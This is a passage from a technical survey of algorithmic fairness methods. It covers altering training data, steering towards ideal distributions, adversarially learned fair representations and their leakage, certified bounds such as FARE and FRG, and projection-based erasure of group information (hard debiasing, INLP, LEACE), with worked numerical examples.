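$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\tilde Y, h(\tilde X))\big] + \lambda\, \rho\big(h(\tilde X), A\big),$$

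where $h$ is the best predictor of the altered labels from the altered features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on fairness. Two budgets limit how far the features and the labels may move. Training repeats four steps:

1. $G$, a neural network, alters the records.
2. The predictor $h$ trains on the altered records without seeing $A$.
3. Another network estimates how strongly the predictions of $h$ depend on $A$.
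4. $G$ changes so as to reduce both the prediction error and this dependence, with a growing penalty if it exceeds a budget.

This approach requires knowing the task in advance, but not the final model. Sohn and colleagues prove that improving $h$ enough also makes a downstream user's model fairer, under three assumptions. The two models must make similar predictions, $h$ must belong to a family flexible enough to include the downstream model, and small changes in the input must cause only small changes in the output. They concede that the last assumption may not hold for decision trees.

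They tested the method on Census Income and two newer census datasets with five kinds of downstream model. It generally achieved a slightly better trade-off between AUC and parity than its competitors. One competitor was reweighing, Kamiran and Calders's formula for weighting each record by its group and label. Reweighing did well with boosted decision trees and less well with the other models. It came last on a measure of the range of good trade-offs a method offers, but this is partly an artefact, since it has no setting to adjust and so offers only one trade-off.

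On one of the newer datasets, where the task is to predict who has public health insurance, they also let the method alter labels. The AUC of a downstream neural network rose from 0.715 to 0.804. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the higher figure measures agreement with altered labels, and Sohn and colleagues warn that training on altered labels makes predictions of the true labels worse.

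The clearest result comes from CelebA, a collection of face photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair. With the original photographs, the classifier found 66% of the blond men and 94% of the blond women. The map lightened the men's hair a little and darkened the women's, and the figures became 78% and 92%. A smaller network was then trained on the altered photographs to imitate a downstream user. Its score for violations of equalized odds, where 0 is perfect, had been 0.342 with the original photographs and fell by 0.229 with a small budget for changes, while its AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.973. An earlier method, which alters photographs to suit one fixed classifier, made that classifier fairer but had almost no effect on the smaller network, so retraining $h$ as the data changes seems to matter.

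Someone who uses the altered data to predict a different outcome has no such assurance. New records must also go through the map $G$, which takes the sensitive attribute $A$ as an input, so whoever makes the predictions needs both the map and each new person's $A$. Sohn and colleagues describe the need for access to the map as a practical obstacle.

### Steering towards an ideal distribution

Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, study how to change the data so that a classifier can be fair without losing accuracy. They call a distribution *ideal* if the most accurate classifier on it is also exactly fair, whatever the relative weights given to wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances. They then look for the ideal distribution closest to the real one, as measured by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions.

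For a single feature that follows a bell curve within each group and label, they give exact conditions for equal opportunity. Let $q_{ya}$ be the share of people with label $y$ in group $a$, and let $\mu_{ya}$ and $\sigma_{ya}$ be the average and standard deviation of their feature. The distribution is ideal if and only if the three quantities

$$\frac{q_{1a}}{q_{0a}}, \qquad \frac{\mu_{1a}-\mu_{0a}}{\sigma_{1a}}, \qquad \frac{\sigma_{1a}}{\sigma_{0a}}$$

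are the same in both groups. Equal values of $q_{1a}/q_{0a}$ mean equal base rates, which reweighing already produces, so Sharma and colleagues describe their method as a second stage after it. The other two conditions require the feature to separate positive from negative labels equally well in both groups.

Take a test on which half of each group deserves to pass, so that reweighing has nothing to correct. The closest ideal distribution that changes only the women's scores looks like this:

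| | Average, negative label | Average, positive label | Standard deviation | Best cut-off | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 70 | 10 | 60 | 84% |
| Women | 45 | 55 | 10 | 50 | 69% |
| Women, steered | 41.6 | 58.4 | 8.4 | 50 | 84% |

On the steered data, the gap in true positive rates disappears. But the best cut-off for women is still 50, so a classifier trained on that data makes the same decisions about real women as before and finds only 69% of those who deserve to pass. The employer can't fix this by steering new applicants' scores, because that requires moving women with a negative label down and women with a positive label up, and a new applicant's label is unknown. In this example, the ideal distribution is what a better test would produce, and the employer doesn't have that test.

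Sharma and colleagues prove that if the classifier that is best on the ideal data is applied to the original population, its gap in true positive rates is at most $\sqrt{8D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the two distributions. In the example $D$ is about 0.042, so the bound is 58 points, while the actual gap is 15. The bound is therefore useful only when the data is already very close to ideal. They also suggest using $D$ to measure bias in a dataset and to guide the collection of better data, and the example fits that use well.

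Finding the closest ideal distribution is a convex problem if only the disadvantaged group's distribution may change. The problem is not convex when both groups' distributions may change, and for a single feature the method searches over a grid of values instead.

They also tested the method on real data, using *Bias in Bios*, a collection of short online biographies from which a classifier has to predict each person's occupation. They steered the representations, the lists of numbers that the language model Llama 2 produced from the biographies, and left the text unchanged. Steering narrowed the gap in true positive rates between men and women in every occupation, and accuracy stayed between 0.77 and 0.79, about the same as for the other methods compared. In many occupations the gap was as small as, or smaller than, with two earlier techniques, one that matches the averages and spreads of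 the two groups and one that deletes group information with a linear map. The method may have done better here than the single-test example would suggest because lining up two groups can help when one classifier serves both. Using the method still requires knowing the sex of every new person, since it moves the two groups differently.

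## Learning an encoding that hides group membership

The methods so far produce data in the same form as the original records. Another option is to replace each person's features with a new list of numbers, a *representation* $Z$, which a trained model called an *encoder* computes from them. The encoder is trained to keep useful information about a person and remove information that would reveal their group. Because it works on all the columns together, it can also remove clues found in combinations of columns, as in the example with two tests.

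### A trusted encoder and an untrusted user

*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) divides the work between two parties. An impartial party, such as a regulator, encodes the original records and passes on only the encodings. A vendor then trains any classifier it likes on them. If the encodings reveal nothing about sex, every such classifier satisfies demographic parity, even if the vendor wants to discriminate, so the regulator doesn't have to check the vendor's model or know what it is for.

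The idea comes from Dwork and colleagues. Their version needed someone to supply a measure of how similar any two people are, and it could not encode people outside the original dataset. Zemel and colleagues learn part of that measure from the data, and their encoder works for new people.

The encodings hide sex only from a vendor who has no other data about the applicants. A vendor who also has the applicants' names can usually guess their sex from those.

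### Prototypes

Zemel and colleagues describe each person by how closely they resemble $K$ *prototypes*, which are invented people with the same features as real ones. Person $n$, with features $x_n$, belongs to prototype $v_k$ with probability

$$M_{nk} = \frac{\exp\big(-d(x_n, v_k)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\big(-d(x_n, v_j)\big)}, \qquad d(x, v) = \sum_i \alpha_i (x_i - v_i)^2.$$

If there are only two prototypes, someone at distance 0 from one and distance 1 from the other belongs to the first with probability 73% and to the second with probability 27%. The weights $\alpha_i$ set how much each feature counts. Each group has its own weights, because a feature can mean different things in different groups. Encoding a new person therefore requires knowing their group.

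Training adjusts the prototypes, the weights $\alpha_i$ and a number $w_k$ between 0 and 1 for each prototype, which is its predicted chance of a positive label. It minimises the sum of three terms:

$$L = \lambda_z L_z + \lambda_x L_x + \lambda_y L_y.$$

- **Equal assignment.** Let $\bar M_k^{(a)}$ be the average of $M_{nk}$ over group $a$. Then $L_z = \sum_k \big|\bar M_k^{(1)} - \bar M_k^{(0)}\big|$, which is zero when both groups use every prototype equally often.
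- **Reconstruction.** $L_x = \sum_n \lVert x_n - \hat x_n \rVert^2$, where $\hat x_n = \sum_k M_{nk} v_k$ is the best guess at the original record from the encoding. This term keeps the encoding useful for other tasks.
- **Prediction.** $L_y = -\sum_n \big[ y_n \log \hat y_n + (1-y_n) \log(1-\hat y_n) \big]$, where $\hat y_n = \sum_k M_{nk} w_k$ is the predicted chance of a positive label.

The proof that equal assignment gives parity takes one line. The average prediction in group $a$, which has $n_a$ members, is

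$$\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{n \in a} \hat y_n = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{n \in a}\sum_k M_{nk} w_k = \sum_k w_k \, \bar M_k^{(a)}.$$

If $L_z = 0$, the averages $\bar M_k^{(a)}$ are the same in both groups, so the average predictions are too. This holds for any values of $w_k$, so a vendor can choose its own for a new task.

But the proof covers average scores, and a vendor usually accepts people whose score passes a cut-off. Suppose that there are two prototypes, with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, so each person's score is their probability of belonging to prototype 1:

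| | Scores | Average | Accepted from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 4 of 4 |
| Women | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 50% | 2 of 4 |

Here $L_z$ is zero and the parity gap is 50 points. The regulator can prevent such a gap by drawing one prototype at random for each person, using the probabilities $M_{nk}$, and releasing only that prototype's number. The parity gap of any classifier trained on those numbers is then at most half of $L_z$. On the test data from Census Income, the two groups' rates differed by at most 0.0027 for any prototype, so with ten prototypes no gap could exceed about 1.4 points. However, two people with identical records can get different prototypes.

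Zemel and colleagues released the probabilities themselves. To test whether these revealed group membership, they trained a second model to predict it, and its accuracy fell well towards the 50% of random guessing on all three datasets. However, that model was also a weighted sum of the $M_{nk}$, and equal assignment is only guaranteed to prevent prediction by models of that kind. They also reused the Census Income encodings, trained with income as the label, to predict people's age with another linear model. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than with a linear model on the original features, and the parity gap was more than 97% smaller.

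### Training against an adversary

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replaced the prototypes with neural networks, which can learn much richer encodings. A mixture of a few templates is a poor description of a photograph, for example. Their design has four networks:

- the encoder $f$ turns a person's features into $Z$;
- the decoder $k$ reconstructs the features from $Z$;
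- the predictor $g$ predicts the label from $Z$;
- the *adversary* $h$ predicts the sensitive attribute from $Z$.

The adversary takes the place of $L_z$. Instead of comparing fixed averages, training asks how well a network can tell the groups apart, and changes the encoder to make that harder. In the notation of Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, the objective is

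$$\min_{f,g,k}\ \max_{h}\ \ \alpha\, L_{\text{pred}}\big(g(Z), Y\big) + \beta\, L_{\text{rec}}\big(k(Z,A), X\big) + \gamma\, S\big(h(Z), A\big),$$

where $S$ is the adversary's score, which is high when it guesses well. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much hiding the group matters compared with prediction and reconstruction. A larger $\gamma$ usually costs accuracy, and if the base rates differ, hiding the group completely puts a floor under the error of any classifier. If both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were zero, the best encoder would give everyone the same $Z$, which hides everything and is useless.

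One training step in Edwards and Storkey's version goes as follows:

1. Draw a small random batch of records, with their labels and sensitive attributes.
2. Encode the batch.
3. Run the decoder, the predictor and the adversary on the encodings.
4. Compute the three terms and add them up with their weights.
5. If it is the adversary's turn, adjust the adversary to raise its score and leave the other networks alone. Otherwise, adjust the encoder, decoder and predictor to lower the total and leave the adversary alone.
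6. Switch turns.

After training, the regulator keeps the encoder and discards the rest.

Madras and colleagues chose a score that bounds the parity gap:

$$S(h) = P\big(h(Z)=1 \mid A=1\big) + P\big(h(Z)=0 \mid A=0\big) - 1.$$

This score is one minus twice the balanced error rate, so the link that Feldman and colleagues used applies here too. If an adversary copies a vendor's classifier and predicts that everyone the classifier accepts belongs to the favoured group, its score equals the classifier's parity gap. The best possible adversary scores at least as well as any such copy, so its score is an upper bound on the parity gap of any classifier trained on $Z$.

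The bound holds only for the best possible adversary, because an adversary network that hasn't learned everything it could from the encoding gives a value that is too low.

Edwards and Storkey scored the adversary by the standard logarithmic loss, which averages over people rather than over groups. Madras and colleagues constructed an example in which this loss gives the adversary the wrong training signal because one group is much larger than the other. On Census Income, Madras and colleagues' score tended to give a better trade-off between accuracy and parity, especially where the parity gap was small.

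### What the adversary gets to see

Giving the adversary the true label as a second input changes the target from demographic parity to equalized odds. Its score then adds up the comparison for each label separately:

$$S_{\text{EO}}(h) = \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \Big[ P\big(h=1 \mid A=1, Y=y\big) + P\big(h=0 \mid A=0, Y=y\big) - 1 \Big].$$

Suppose that, for the ten job applicants, the encoder gives $Z = 1$ to the six people the employer accepted and $Z = 0$ to the other four. An adversary that sees only $Z$ can guess "man" for every 1 and "woman" for every 0, which is right for four of the five men and three of the five women, and scores 0.4. An adversary that also sees the label learns nothing more from $Z$, because everyone with the same label has the same $Z$. It scores zero, so its score gives no reason to change the encoding. Equalized odds therefore allow the encoding to keep any information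 about sex that the label contains, including the employer's bias.

Madras and colleagues prove that the best possible value of $S_{\text{EO}}$ bounds the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates, again for every classifier trained on $Z$. For equal opportunity, the score keeps only the term for the positive label. These two bounds apply to the label used in training, so they don't cover a vendor who predicts a different label.

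The adversary can also see less. In the method of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, it reads only the prediction $\hat Y$, plus the true label if the target is equalized odds. There is no separate encoder to release. Training changes the predictor's parameters $W$ in the direction opposite to

$$u - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v - \alpha v,$$

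where $u$ is the gradient of the prediction error, the direction in which a change to $W$ raises that error fastest, and $v$ is the gradient of the adversary's error. The first term improves the predictions. The second removes the part of that change that lies along the adversary's gradient, so that better predictions don't help the adversary. The third actively makes the adversary worse.

They tested this on Census Income, with a logistic regression as the predictor and equalized odds as the target. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates became almost equal:

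| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The classifier still misses nearly as many high-earning women as before. The false negative rates match because it now misses more high-earning men.

An adversary given only the predictions can detect only the gap in those predictions between groups. Madras and colleagues show that when such an adversary is optimal, the method amounts to adding that gap to the training loss. This is enough if the same party trains and uses the classifier, but it doesn't stop someone else from training a different classifier on the network's internal representation.

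Madras and colleagues measured how much this matters using insurance records from over 60,000 patients, with being older than 70 as the sensitive attribute. They trained encoders without specifying the eventual task, then trained an ordinary classifier on each encoding for each of ten types of medical claim. The sum of the two equalized-odds gaps, averaged over the ten tasks, was 0.26 for classifiers trained on the original records, 0.25 when the adversary had received only predictions, and 0.16 when it had received $Z$. The encoder trained against the stronger adversary was the fairest of the five approaches on seven of the ten tasks.

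A new network could still predict the age group from that encoder's output with 76.1% accuracy. Always guessing the larger group gives about 74%, so the output still contained a little information about age group.

### Unstable training, collapse and leakage

The encoder and the adversary have to improve at about the same pace. Edwards and Storkey explain that an adversary that is too good gives the encoder only a weak signal about how to improve, while one that is too bad gives an uninformative signal. They tried skipping the adversary's updates when its accuracy rose above 90%, and the encoder's when that accuracy fell below 60%, which sometimes helped. Zhang and colleagues had to raise $\alpha$ steadily during training while shrinking the size of each step. Without this, their classifier often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, and wrong settings made training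 diverge quickly. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) introduces a more stable, damped form of the training, but still warns that a strong adversary may recover what a weak one missed.

Training can also collapse, with the encoder losing the useful information along with the information about group membership. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race. When they gave the adversary five times its normal weight, the sentiment classifier's accuracy dropped to 50%, which is chance. With ten adversaries at once, the model could not learn the main task.

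Their main result concerns *leakage*, the group information that a new classifier can still recover from a supposedly fair representation. They froze each trained encoder and trained a second network, the *attacker*, to predict the sensitive attribute from the encoder's output. The attacker had the same architecture and training data as the adversary. Both groups were equally common, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

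| Task | Attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy at the end of training was around 50% in every case, so looking only at the adversary would have suggested that the attribute was gone. The attacker did even better on tweets not used in training, reaching 59.7% for race in the sentiment task.

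A likely reason is that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains, so the adversary must keep adjusting, while the encoder only has to defeat the adversary's current rule. The attacker can train for longer, on an encoder that is now fixed. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the explanation that the encoder had merely memorised how to remove group information from its training tweets, because attackers succeeded on those too. They found that part of the signal came from rare words, which the encoder had probably seen too seldom to learn to hide.

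They tried larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries cut the leakage of race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, and larger adversaries helped with gender and age but not with race. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed the leakage completely. The race labels came from a model that uses location and wording, which made race unusually easy to predict from text, so the figures for race are probably near the high end. The experiments are from 2018 and used small networks, but *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also reports that a simple logistic regression recovered considerable information after adversarial training had seemed to remove it.

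Measured leakage depends on the attacker, so a low figure shows only that the attackers tried did badly. *TEMPER* (2026), a paper on face recognition, defines leakage as the success of the strongest attacker on people it has never seen, because an attacker could otherwise recognise a person and look up their sex. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) used a linear map to remove group information from the representations of two image models, then measured leakage separately among people with the same diagnosis. The standard combination of attackers reached AUCs of 0.671 and 0.648 on the two models, while a small neural network alone reached 0.723 and 0.731.

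### Why some encoders can't forget

Leakage may not be a matter of poor training alone. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, argue that many encoders are incapable of removing information. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to each number. Functions such as the sigmoid and tanh never turn two different inputs into the same output. If the matrices don't merge any two records either, every distinct record gets a distinct encoding, and whoever has the encodings can in principle work back to the records. The *mutual information*, the total amount that one variable reveals about another, is then the same before and after:

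$$I(Z; A) = I(X; A).$$

An encoder could, for example, encode every man as 0.500001 and every woman as 0.500002. An adversary might fail to detect the difference, but another classifier could still use it to tell the groups apart. Rounding the encodings to two decimal places or adding enough random noise would destroy it.

The theorem is narrower than it sounds. It doesn't account for the rounding that every computer does, and its proof assumes that the matrices don't merge records, which is false for an encoder that gives everyone the same output. It also doesn't cover functions such as ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. And information that exists in principle can be too hard to extract in practice, so experiments are needed to find out whether it is.

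Cerrato and colleagues trained eight methods on six datasets, with fairness weights from 0 to 1, for about 225,000 model fits in total. To test whether the encodings still revealed group membership, they attacked them with AutoML, software that tries many kinds of model and settings and keeps the best, and ran it about 110,000 times. With the four methods that add random noise to the encoding or round it to a few values, the attacker's AUC approached 0.5, the level of guessing, as the fairness weight increased. With the other four, the attacker stayed well above chance at many or all settings. Those four include the adversarial method and Zemel and colleagues' prototype method, which releases exact probabilities. An adversarial encoder with ReLU, which the theorem doesn't cover, did not remove the information consistently either.

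The pattern fits the theory, but with four methods on each side, other differences between the methods could contribute. The most useful comparison is between two versions of one method, one with random on-off units and one that only rounds. Both hid group membership at high fairness weights, so rounding without randomness seems to be enough.

The methods differed little in the fairness of their own predictions. On COMPAS, the adversarial method's predictions were fairly even across groups, but its representation still revealed the sensitive attribute. Cerrato and colleagues argue that this happens because, when the label and the attribute are correlated, a classifier that predicts the label badly will also treat the groups more evenly. Fair predictions on one task are therefore poor evidence that a representation is safe to give to a vendor.

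### Bounds for every classifier

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) designs the encoder so that the best possible attacker is easy to work out, which avoids having to try one attacker after another. The encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into a limited number of leaves and gives everyone in a leaf the same encoding. A classifier trained on the encodings can therefore only accept or reject whole leaves, or accept a random share of a leaf.

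Suppose that a tree has three leaves:

| | Leaf 1 | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Women | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The best attacker guesses "man" in leaf 1, "woman" in leaf 3 and either one in leaf 2. If it guesses "man" in leaf 2, it correctly identifies 80% of men and 40% of women, so its score is $0.8 + 0.4 - 1 = 0.2$. No classifier trained on these leaves can therefore have a parity gap above 20 points, and a classifier that accepts only leaf 1 reaches that limit.

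With real data, the shares in the table are estimates from a sample. Jovanović and colleagues therefore replace each estimate with a cautious upper limit:

1. Train the tree on one part of the data, and use the same part to limit how far the overall shares of men and women could be from the estimates.
2. On a second part, count the men and women in each leaf, and work out how lopsided the leaf's true mixture could plausibly be.
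3. On a third part, estimate how many people fall into each leaf, add a margin for chance, and average the limits from step 2 accordingly.

The three steps together fail with probability at most 5%, so with 95% confidence no classifier trained on the encodings has a parity gap larger than the certificate $T^*$. The certificate holds whatever the shape of the data and whatever model the vendor uses, provided the sample consists of independent draws from the population the vendor will deal with. The tree-building algorithm chooses splits that make each leaf as uniform as possible in its labels and as mixed as possible in its groups, with a weight to balance the two. The encoder, unlike the prototype method, doesn't need a new person's sex.

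On a health dataset with age as the sensitive attribute, one encoding gave an accuracy of 79.3%, a measured gap of 26.2 points and a certificate of 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same encodings, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Several had gaps well above 26.2 points, but all stayed below 39.1. The method's best accuracy on any of the datasets was within 1.5 points of that of a classifier trained on the original features.

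The certificates become loose when the encoding is reused for other tasks. For five medical conditions that the tree had not been trained on, classifiers with measured gaps of at most 20 points had certificates of 48 to 73 points. Certificates of 12 points were possible for three of the five conditions, but with lower accuracy. More data tightens the certificates because each leaf contains more people.

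With *FARE* the user finds out the bound after training. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the user set the largest acceptable gap $\varepsilon$ and the acceptable chance of error $\delta$ beforehand. Their method, FRG, has three stages:

1. **Candidate selection.** On 90% of the data, train an encoder that keeps as much information as possible while its estimated worst gap stays within $\varepsilon$.
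2. **Adversarial inference.** Freeze the encoder and train an adversary on its output.
3. **Fairness test.** Run the adversary on the remaining 10% and compute an upper confidence limit for its gap between the groups. If the limit is at most $\varepsilon$, release the encoder. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The method doesn't retry after a failure, because with enough attempts some unfair encoder would pass by chance. The encoder adds random noise, so Cerrato and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it.

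The guarantee assumes the best possible adversary in the second stage. In practice the adversary is a trained network, so a stronger attacker might exist, which is the weakness Elazar and Goldberg found. The weakness is smaller here because the adversary trains on a frozen encoder. The confidence limit also uses a $t$-test, which is only approximately valid and needs a large sample. *FARE* doesn't need the best possible adversary or the $t$-test approximation.

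Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six other methods, including *FARE*, on Census Income, a newer census dataset and health records, training each method 20 times with $\delta = 0.1$. FRG kept the gap within $\varepsilon$ in at least 90% of runs and returned a solution in at least 90%. Most of the others exceeded the limit more often, especially when $\varepsilon$ was small or when the downstream task was to predict the sensitive attribute itself. *FARE* also stayed within the limit, but its certificates were often several times larger than $\varepsilon$, and its predictions tended to be less accurate. Twenty runs are a weak check on a 10% failure rate, because a method with a true failure rate of 20% would still fail at most twice in about a fifth of such experiments.

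Other bounds are easier to compute but guarantee less. *FairSplit* (2026) bounds the difference between the groups' average outputs, using quantities that anyone can compute from the trained model and the data. But the bound applies only to the model's own final layer, so it doesn't cover a different classifier that a vendor trains on the representation.

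## Deleting group information by projection

Adversarial training changes the encoder. Many people who build classifiers can't do that, because they start from a representation that someone else has trained, such as the numbers a language model produces for a text. They can still edit those numbers, most simply with a *projection*, a linear map that deletes some directions of the representation and keeps the rest. For example, setting the first of two numbers to zero is a projection. The hard part is choosing which directions to delete.

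### The gender direction in word embeddings

The idea became popular through word embeddings, which give every word a vector, a list of (often 300) numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. Differences between vectors often carry meaning, so subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same arithmetic reproduces stereotypes, including the one in its title, in an embedding trained on Google News articles.

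Their remedy, *hard debiasing*, has three steps:

1. **Find the gender direction.** Take ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtract one vector from the other in each pair, and find the direction $g$ that accounts for most of the variation among the ten differences.
2. **Neutralise.** For every word that is not gendered by definition, delete the part along $g$ and rescale the vector to length 1:
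$$w \leftarrow \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert}.$$
3. **Equalise.** Adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along $g$. Every neutral word is then equally close to both.

Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies to the pair "she" and "he" and asked ten crowd workers to judge each one. The share of analogies in which at least half the workers found a gender stereotype fell from 19% before debiasing to 6% afterwards. The embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse" before debiasing and "physician" afterwards. Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points.

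Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that the method mostly hides the bias. After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The similarity of two words is the product of their components along $g$ plus the contribution of all the other directions. For 327 occupation words, the average size of the component along $g$ was only 0.08, so the gender direction contributes about $0.08 \times 0.08 = 0.006$ to the similarity of two typical occupations, on a scale that goes up to 1. Deleting that direction therefore barely changes which words are close to each other.

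Gonen and Goldberg took the words that had leaned most strongly towards one gender and tested what remained:

| Test | Before | After hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting 1,000 words into two clusters, agreement with gender | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Predicting the gender lean of 4,000 words after training on 1,000 others | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Correlation between a word's original lean and that of its neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 |

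The first two tests used extreme words, which are the easiest to sort, so the percentages would be lower for ordinary vocabulary. The third test covered the whole reduced vocabulary, and the correlation hardly changed.

### Repeating the projection

A method that learns the directions from data can find more of them than a person can list. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP):

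1. Train a linear classifier to predict the sensitive attribute $A$ from the representation $z$. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score $w \cdot z$.
2. Delete the direction $w$ from every vector:
$$z \leftarrow z - \frac{w \cdot z}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$
The score is now zero for everyone, so this classifier is useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than guessing the larger group.

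The directions that don't affect a classifier's score form its *nullspace*, which gives the method its name.

On word vectors, 35 rounds of projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-leaning from female-leaning words from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds with learned directions reduced it to 54.4%, while deleting ten directions taken from hand-picked word pairs left it at 80.7%. The words' neighbourhoods changed less. For occupations, the correlation between a word's original lean and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

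Ravfogel and colleagues also used INLP on the *Bias in Bios* biographies. With vectors from the language model BERT, accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the typical gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.184 to 0.095. This took 300 rounds, each of which removed one dimension from the 768-dimensional BERT vectors.

The method needs many rounds partly because the direction that best predicts the group is usually not the direction in which the groups differ. Suppose that everyone takes two tests. The second score, $z_2$, measures skill. The first measures the same skill, plus a bonus for men or a penalty for women, plus luck:

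$$z_1 = z_2 + A + \varepsilon.$$

Here $A$ is $+1$ for men and $-1$ for women, with equally many of each. Skill and luck both have average 0 and variance 1, and skill, luck and sex are independent of one another. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the two scores and their covariance $c$ with $A$ are then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

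The groups differ only on the first score, where men average 1 and women $-1$. But the best linear predictor of sex is the difference $z_1 - z_2 = A + \varepsilon$, because subtracting the second score cancels out skill. The first round of INLP therefore deletes the direction $(1,-1)$, which replaces both scores with their average. The average still contains half of the bonus, so another classifier can still predict sex from it. The second round deletes the only direction left, so everyone ends up with $(0,0)$, and INLP has removed even the second score, which contained no information about sex.

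With hundreds of dimensions the damage is more gradual, but it accumulates. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that every projection shortens the vectors, so enough projections would reduce them to zero. The loss is worst when the attribute and the label are strongly correlated. In one of Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments, the task was to recognise happy tweets, and a model classified 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones as written by Black authors. INLP cut the gap in true positive rates from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

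A single projection is enough if it deletes the direction in which the group averages differ. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that this *mean projection* hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, while disturbing the other relationships between words less. In the example, mean projection turns $(z_1, z_2)$ into $(0, z_2)$.

### LEACE: the smallest sufficient change

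Why one projection is enough, and which one does the least damage, became clear with Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure. They prove that a linear classifier can learn nothing about $A$ from a representation exactly when

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Z, A) = 0,$$

which is the same as saying that every group has the same average vector. "Nothing" has a precise meaning here. No linear score has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, a class that includes the usual logistic loss.

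If the group averages are equal, any linear score has the same average in both groups. Because the loss is convex, the average loss in each group is at least the loss at that average score, so a constant guess with that value does at least as well. If the group averages differ, the logistic loss at the best constant guess has a non-zero slope in the direction of that difference, so a small enough tilt of the score in that direction lowers the loss.

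A linear map $P$ changes the covariance from $c$ to $Pc$, so a projection hides $A$ from linear classifiers if and only if it sends $c$ to zero. Many projections do this. LEACE is the one with the smallest average squared change to the vectors. For two groups, if $\mu$ is the average vector and $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the formula is

$$r(z) = z - c\;\frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}.$$

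The numerator is, up to a constant factor, the best linear guess at the person's group. LEACE moves each person's data along $c$ by an amount proportional to that guess. With more than two groups, LEACE rescales the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, deletes the directions that covary with the group, and undoes the rescaling.

For the two test scores,

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac12 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c^\top \Sigma^{-1} = \left(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12\right), \qquad c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c = \tfrac12.$$

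The fraction is therefore $z_1 - z_2$, and

$$r(z) = \begin{pmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}(z_1 - z_2) = \begin{pmatrix} z_2 \\ z_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The average squared change under LEACE is the variance of $z_1 - z_2$, which is $3 - 2 + 1 = 2$. The mean projection is an *orthogonal* projection, which moves every point at right angles to the space it keeps. It gives $(0, z_2)$, so its average squared change is the variance of $z_1$, which is 3. LEACE changes the data less because it replaces the biased score with the best estimate of it from the unbiased one, instead of with zero.

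| Method | Result | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | $(0, 0)$ | 4 |
| Orthogonal projection | $(0, z_2)$ | 3 |
| LEACE | $(z_2, z_2)$ | 2 |
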